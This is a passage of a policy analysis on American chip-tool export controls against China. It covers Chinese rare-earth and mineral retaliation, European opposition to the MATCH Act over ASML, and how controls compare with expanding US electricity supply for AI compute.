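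Local content figures, such as the toolmaker SMEE's, are inconclusive because a machine can be almost entirely Chinese and still be too slow for a modern factory. The number of advanced wafers that Chinese machines process would be a better measure, but nobody publishes it.

Chinese statements conflict on whether American controls hurt China's chip industry. Martin Lau of Tencent expects the newest controls to help it, and the Global Times has published an article called "Higher walls, stronger innovation". But the Chinese Commerce Ministry says that the controls seriously damage Chinese companies and demands that Washington end them (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). Officials have reason to claim both that the controls are unjust and that they don't work. Beijing's 2025 request that Washington relax the HBM control is better evidence of their effect,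 because Beijing used bargaining power on it that it could have used for something else.

Controls can speed up Chinese industry and still leave China with less compute for a long time. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that a control halves Chinese output at first but raises annual output growth from 60% to 100%. Output then takes about three years to reach the level it would have had without the control. If the control instead cuts output to an eleventh, as in Epoch AI's memory test, catching up takes almost 11 years. The objection that controls speed up Chinese industry is therefore weaker the more a control denies China. Limits on tools that Chinese companies can nearly match are the most likely to backfire.

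### Rare earths and reluctant allies

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium. In October 2025 Beijing added five more and applied its rules to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with chips. Beijing suspended the October rules after trade talks, and in November 2026 extended the suspension only to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

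A second set of Chinese restrictions is more closely linked to memory. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced the HBM control and new tool rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. It later suspended that ban too. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that the suspension now lasts until 27 January 2027. If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, Beijing can retaliate within weeks by letting both suspensions lapse.

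Beijing has retaliated several times in 2026. In June it restricted exports to ten American companies, including the rare-earth miner MP Materials, after the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the step as largely symbolic for magnet exports. In August the Commerce Ministry promised further countermeasures if Washington added restrictions (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)).

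Beijing doesn't retaliate automatically, though. On 17 November the ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented chips (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). A week later, news came out that Beijing was extending its suspension of export curbs on gallium and the other metals. It may have wanted to protect the trade truce, which the two governments had just renewed before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

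ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might react less strongly to a law than to a presidential order, because Trump could blame Congress. As a precedent, it cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which tied Soviet trade privileges to emigration and, it says, caused little backlash. But that precedent is not very reassuring, because Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with Washington within weeks of the law.

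European allies also object to the MATCH Act. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government's opposition. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). The Netherlands has the most at stake, through ASML. China provides about a fifth of the company's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut its 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). Germany also has a stake because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

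Washington has failed before to make companies in Europe follow its export controls. In 1982 Ronald Reagan ordered the European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told them to carry on, and he withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk points out that the MATCH Act follows years of negotiation and that the Dutch and Japanese already accept some American authority over chip tools. Still, the threat would be hard to carry out if the Dutch government told ASML to keep servicing SMIC's machines, because Washington would have to punish the company that TSMC, and therefore Nvidia, depends on for lithography.

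### If electricity decides later

Musk's forecast implies a different view of these controls from Huang's, because Musk accepts that the lack of ASML's best machines holds China back for now. If Musk is right that China will have good chips by 2029 or 2030, the controls will be useful for only a few more years. They delay China, and their value depends on what the United States does in the meantime.

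We can estimate the delay from controls by extending the earlier calculation, in which Huawei makes 18 million H100e in 2030 and doubles its output every year. American compute per watt improves by 40% a year, so Huawei gains about 43% a year on the United States. At that rate, a control that halves Huawei's output would delay it from overtaking the United States by about two years. Doubling America's annual power additions would have the same effect.

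| Year in which Huawei's output overtakes American additions | America adds 10 GW a year | America adds 20 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei makes 18 million H100e in 2030 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Huawei makes 9 million H100e in 2030 | 2035 | 2037 |

These dates depend on Huawei doubling its output for years, which is far from certain, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Tool controls reduce the compute China adds, and new power supplies increase what America adds. Someone undecided between the two views can therefore support both policies, and each would partly make up for the other if it failed.

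Controls alone are a poor long-term plan for anyone who thinks electricity will matter more later. China will also use the extra years to build power stations, train engineers and improve its own tools. If American construction stays at 10 GW a year, the control in the table only delays the same outcome from 2033 to 2035. That delay could still matter a great deal if the most important AI systems arrive during those two years, or if American companies use the time to fix software flaws before Chinese models can find them. It would matter much less if AI spreads slowly over decades.

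More electricity in the United States would also make the controls easier to keep, because Nvidia and its suppliers have more reason to lobby for sales to China when American customers can't power new chips.

The two policies could conflict if Beijing retaliates by limiting exports of transformers and switchgear. Tighter tool controls could then slow American construction. The United States would be safer if it found other suppliers, or built up stocks, before tightening the controls.
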